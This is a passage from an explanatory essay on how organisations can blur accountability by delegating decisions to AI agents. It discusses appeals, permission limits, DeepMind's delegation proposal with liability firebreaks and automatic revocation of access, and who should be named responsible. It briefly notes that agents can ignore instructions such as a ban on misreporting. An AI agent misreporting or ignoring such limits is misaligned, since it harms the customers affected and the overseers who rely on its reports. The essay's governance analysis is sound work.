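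Schmitz and Bryson call for AI systems that staff can verify and for clear, fair lines of accountability that lead to humans. They would also allow AI only where it does not weaken a public body's legitimacy or its "stewardship", the work of keeping conditions stable over the long term. They cite Bernardo Zacka's argument that stewardship depends on officials having different moral outlooks, because some of them will question an instruction or report abuse. An agency that replaces these officials with an AI system to escape blame may therefore lose the people who would have warned it.

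The difference between public bodies and companies is one of degree. If every insurer in a country used the same agent, a policyholder would gain little by switching. An unexplained decision by the only large employer in a town can do nearly as much harm as one by a government office. What an organization owes the people it affects may depend more on whether they can leave than on who owns it.

### Records, disclosure and appeals

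An organization that wants an AI agent's benefits without laundering its own agency can take several precautions. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind them, but there seems to be no published test of whether any of these precautions reduces laundering.

The easiest safeguard is to write down the reason for each deployment before it begins, along with the alternatives that the organization rejected. This would have given the small charity evidence that it had screened its applications honestly. It would not stop the university that filed a memo about "consistency", unless the rule also required the university to keep the trial results of the agents it turned down. The record should also name any expected harm to customers plainly, because people in the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues cheated less when the dial's labels described the behavior as cheating.

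The organization can also disclose what it cannot check, ideally before customers sign up. But customers may not read the notice, and an insurer could answer complaints by saying that customers had agreed to it.

Limits on an agent's permissions mainly reduce the harm it can do. They also help with accountability, because somebody has to decide each permission and can later explain it. Instructions to the agent, such as the ban on misreporting that Köbis and colleagues tested, can also help, but they are weaker than withholding a permission because an agent can ignore them.

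A route for exceptions and appeals does the most to prevent an accountability sink, provided the person who hears the appeal can change the decision, but it takes staff time. If the insurer refuses 800 claims a month and 5% of those customers appeal, its staff would have 40 appeals to hear. At an hour each, these would take all the time staff now spend on the random sample. Doing both would take 80 hours a month, or about half of one full-time reviewer's time.

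Hearing appeals is not enough if the insurer treats each one as an isolated mistake. If 20 of the 40 customers win, somebody should ask what the agent is getting wrong and whether the insurer should keep using it. Otherwise those customers get their money, but their complaints don't change how the system works.

### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, has the most detailed plan for keeping track of responsibility among AI agents. It proposes rules for people and agents that pass tasks to one another, sometimes through long chains.

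Under an approach called "contract-first decomposition", a delegator may hand over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator must keep dividing it until each part can be verified.

This could help the shop owner who cannot read code. The owner could make 20 test purchases and compare the charges with a bank statement. That would reveal a fault that charges every customer twice, but perhaps not one that appears only when two customers pay at once. Other tasks cannot be divided at all. A company can check that an agent's layoff list contains 50 names and follows the stated criteria, but not that these were the right 50 people to dismiss.

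Tomašev and colleagues would also give agents only the permissions a task needs and, for dangerous work, only until the work is done. An agent that passes on part of a task could pass on only the permissions for that part. The system would withdraw access automatically if an agent began to behave suspiciously.

Responsibility would follow the chain of contracts. If A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B answers to A for all of it, even if C is at fault. In a long chain, the person at the start could not reasonably check every agent. So the plan adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom.

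The agent doing the work would put up money in advance in case of a dispute. The delegator could challenge the result within a set period by putting up a matching sum. If automatic methods failed to settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide it.

These rules would make it much harder for a delegator to say that nobody knows which agent did what. But they mostly protect the parties to the contracts. The policyholder with the flooded kitchen has no contract with the insurer's agents and could not use this procedure to challenge them. The permanent record would show that the insurer gave the claim to an agent, but not why. Since the law does not treat an AI agent as a person, an agent can accept liability only if a person or company takes legal responsibility for it. An insurer whose vendor accepted all the liability might feel less need to explain itself.

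Tomašev and colleagues recognize the danger of adding people to a delegation chain merely to absorb liability. They want the system to require a justification from human overseers when a case is uncertain but rarely interrupt them otherwise, because people who get too many requests start approving them out of habit. They also worry that careful checking will cost so much that only rich users get it, so they propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone. This is only a proposed design, and its effect on how organizations explain themselves is unknown.

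### Naming a person or governing the system

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group consulted a panel of experts, which recommended that organizations name a human who is responsible for every decision an agent makes, and that they govern the whole system instead of its separate parts. Both recommendations sound sensible, but following one can make it harder to follow the other.

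Naming a person gives the policyholder somebody to ask. It may also improve the work, since studies reviewed by RAND found that people rely less blindly on a machine when they are accountable for their accuracy. But an insurer that names one employee for 4,000 decisions a month has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. Tech Policy Press' *Where is accountability when governments deploy AI* argues that a human reviewer preserved accountability when software only advised officials, because people could see where the judgment was made. Agents combine data, weigh objectives and act continuously, so a reviewer may have no single moment to step in.

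Governing the whole system avoids blaming that reviewer for everything, but it can leave nobody in particular to ask for an explanation. Davies illustrates the problem with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, an example he takes from Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart. One can blame the contractor Morton Thiokol for ignoring warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. One can also blame poor communication between the contractor and NASA, NASA's new habit of launching unless someone could identify a specific danger, or the competition for funds that pushed NASA to keep to its schedule. All of these explanations can be true at once. Whoever decides how broadly to investigate therefore strongly influences who gets blamed, and a board that prefers not to name anyone can always broaden the investigation.

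The two recommendations are easier to combine if the organization names an owner for each decision that people make. No one at the insurer decides most of the 4,000 claims, but people chose the agent, set its payout target, decided how many files staff would read, and approved the words "full assessment". For an individual claim, the named person should be the one who hears the appeal. Governing the whole system would then mean keeping the list of decisions and owners complete, including decisions that fall between departments, and checking how the decisions work together.

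Naming an owner for an agent can still produce a scapegoat. The insurer might name a claims manager even though the finance director set the budget that ruled out more reviewers. Davies's law suggests that if the claims manager could not hire another reviewer, change the payout target or switch off the agent without the finance director's permission, the finance director should be named as well.
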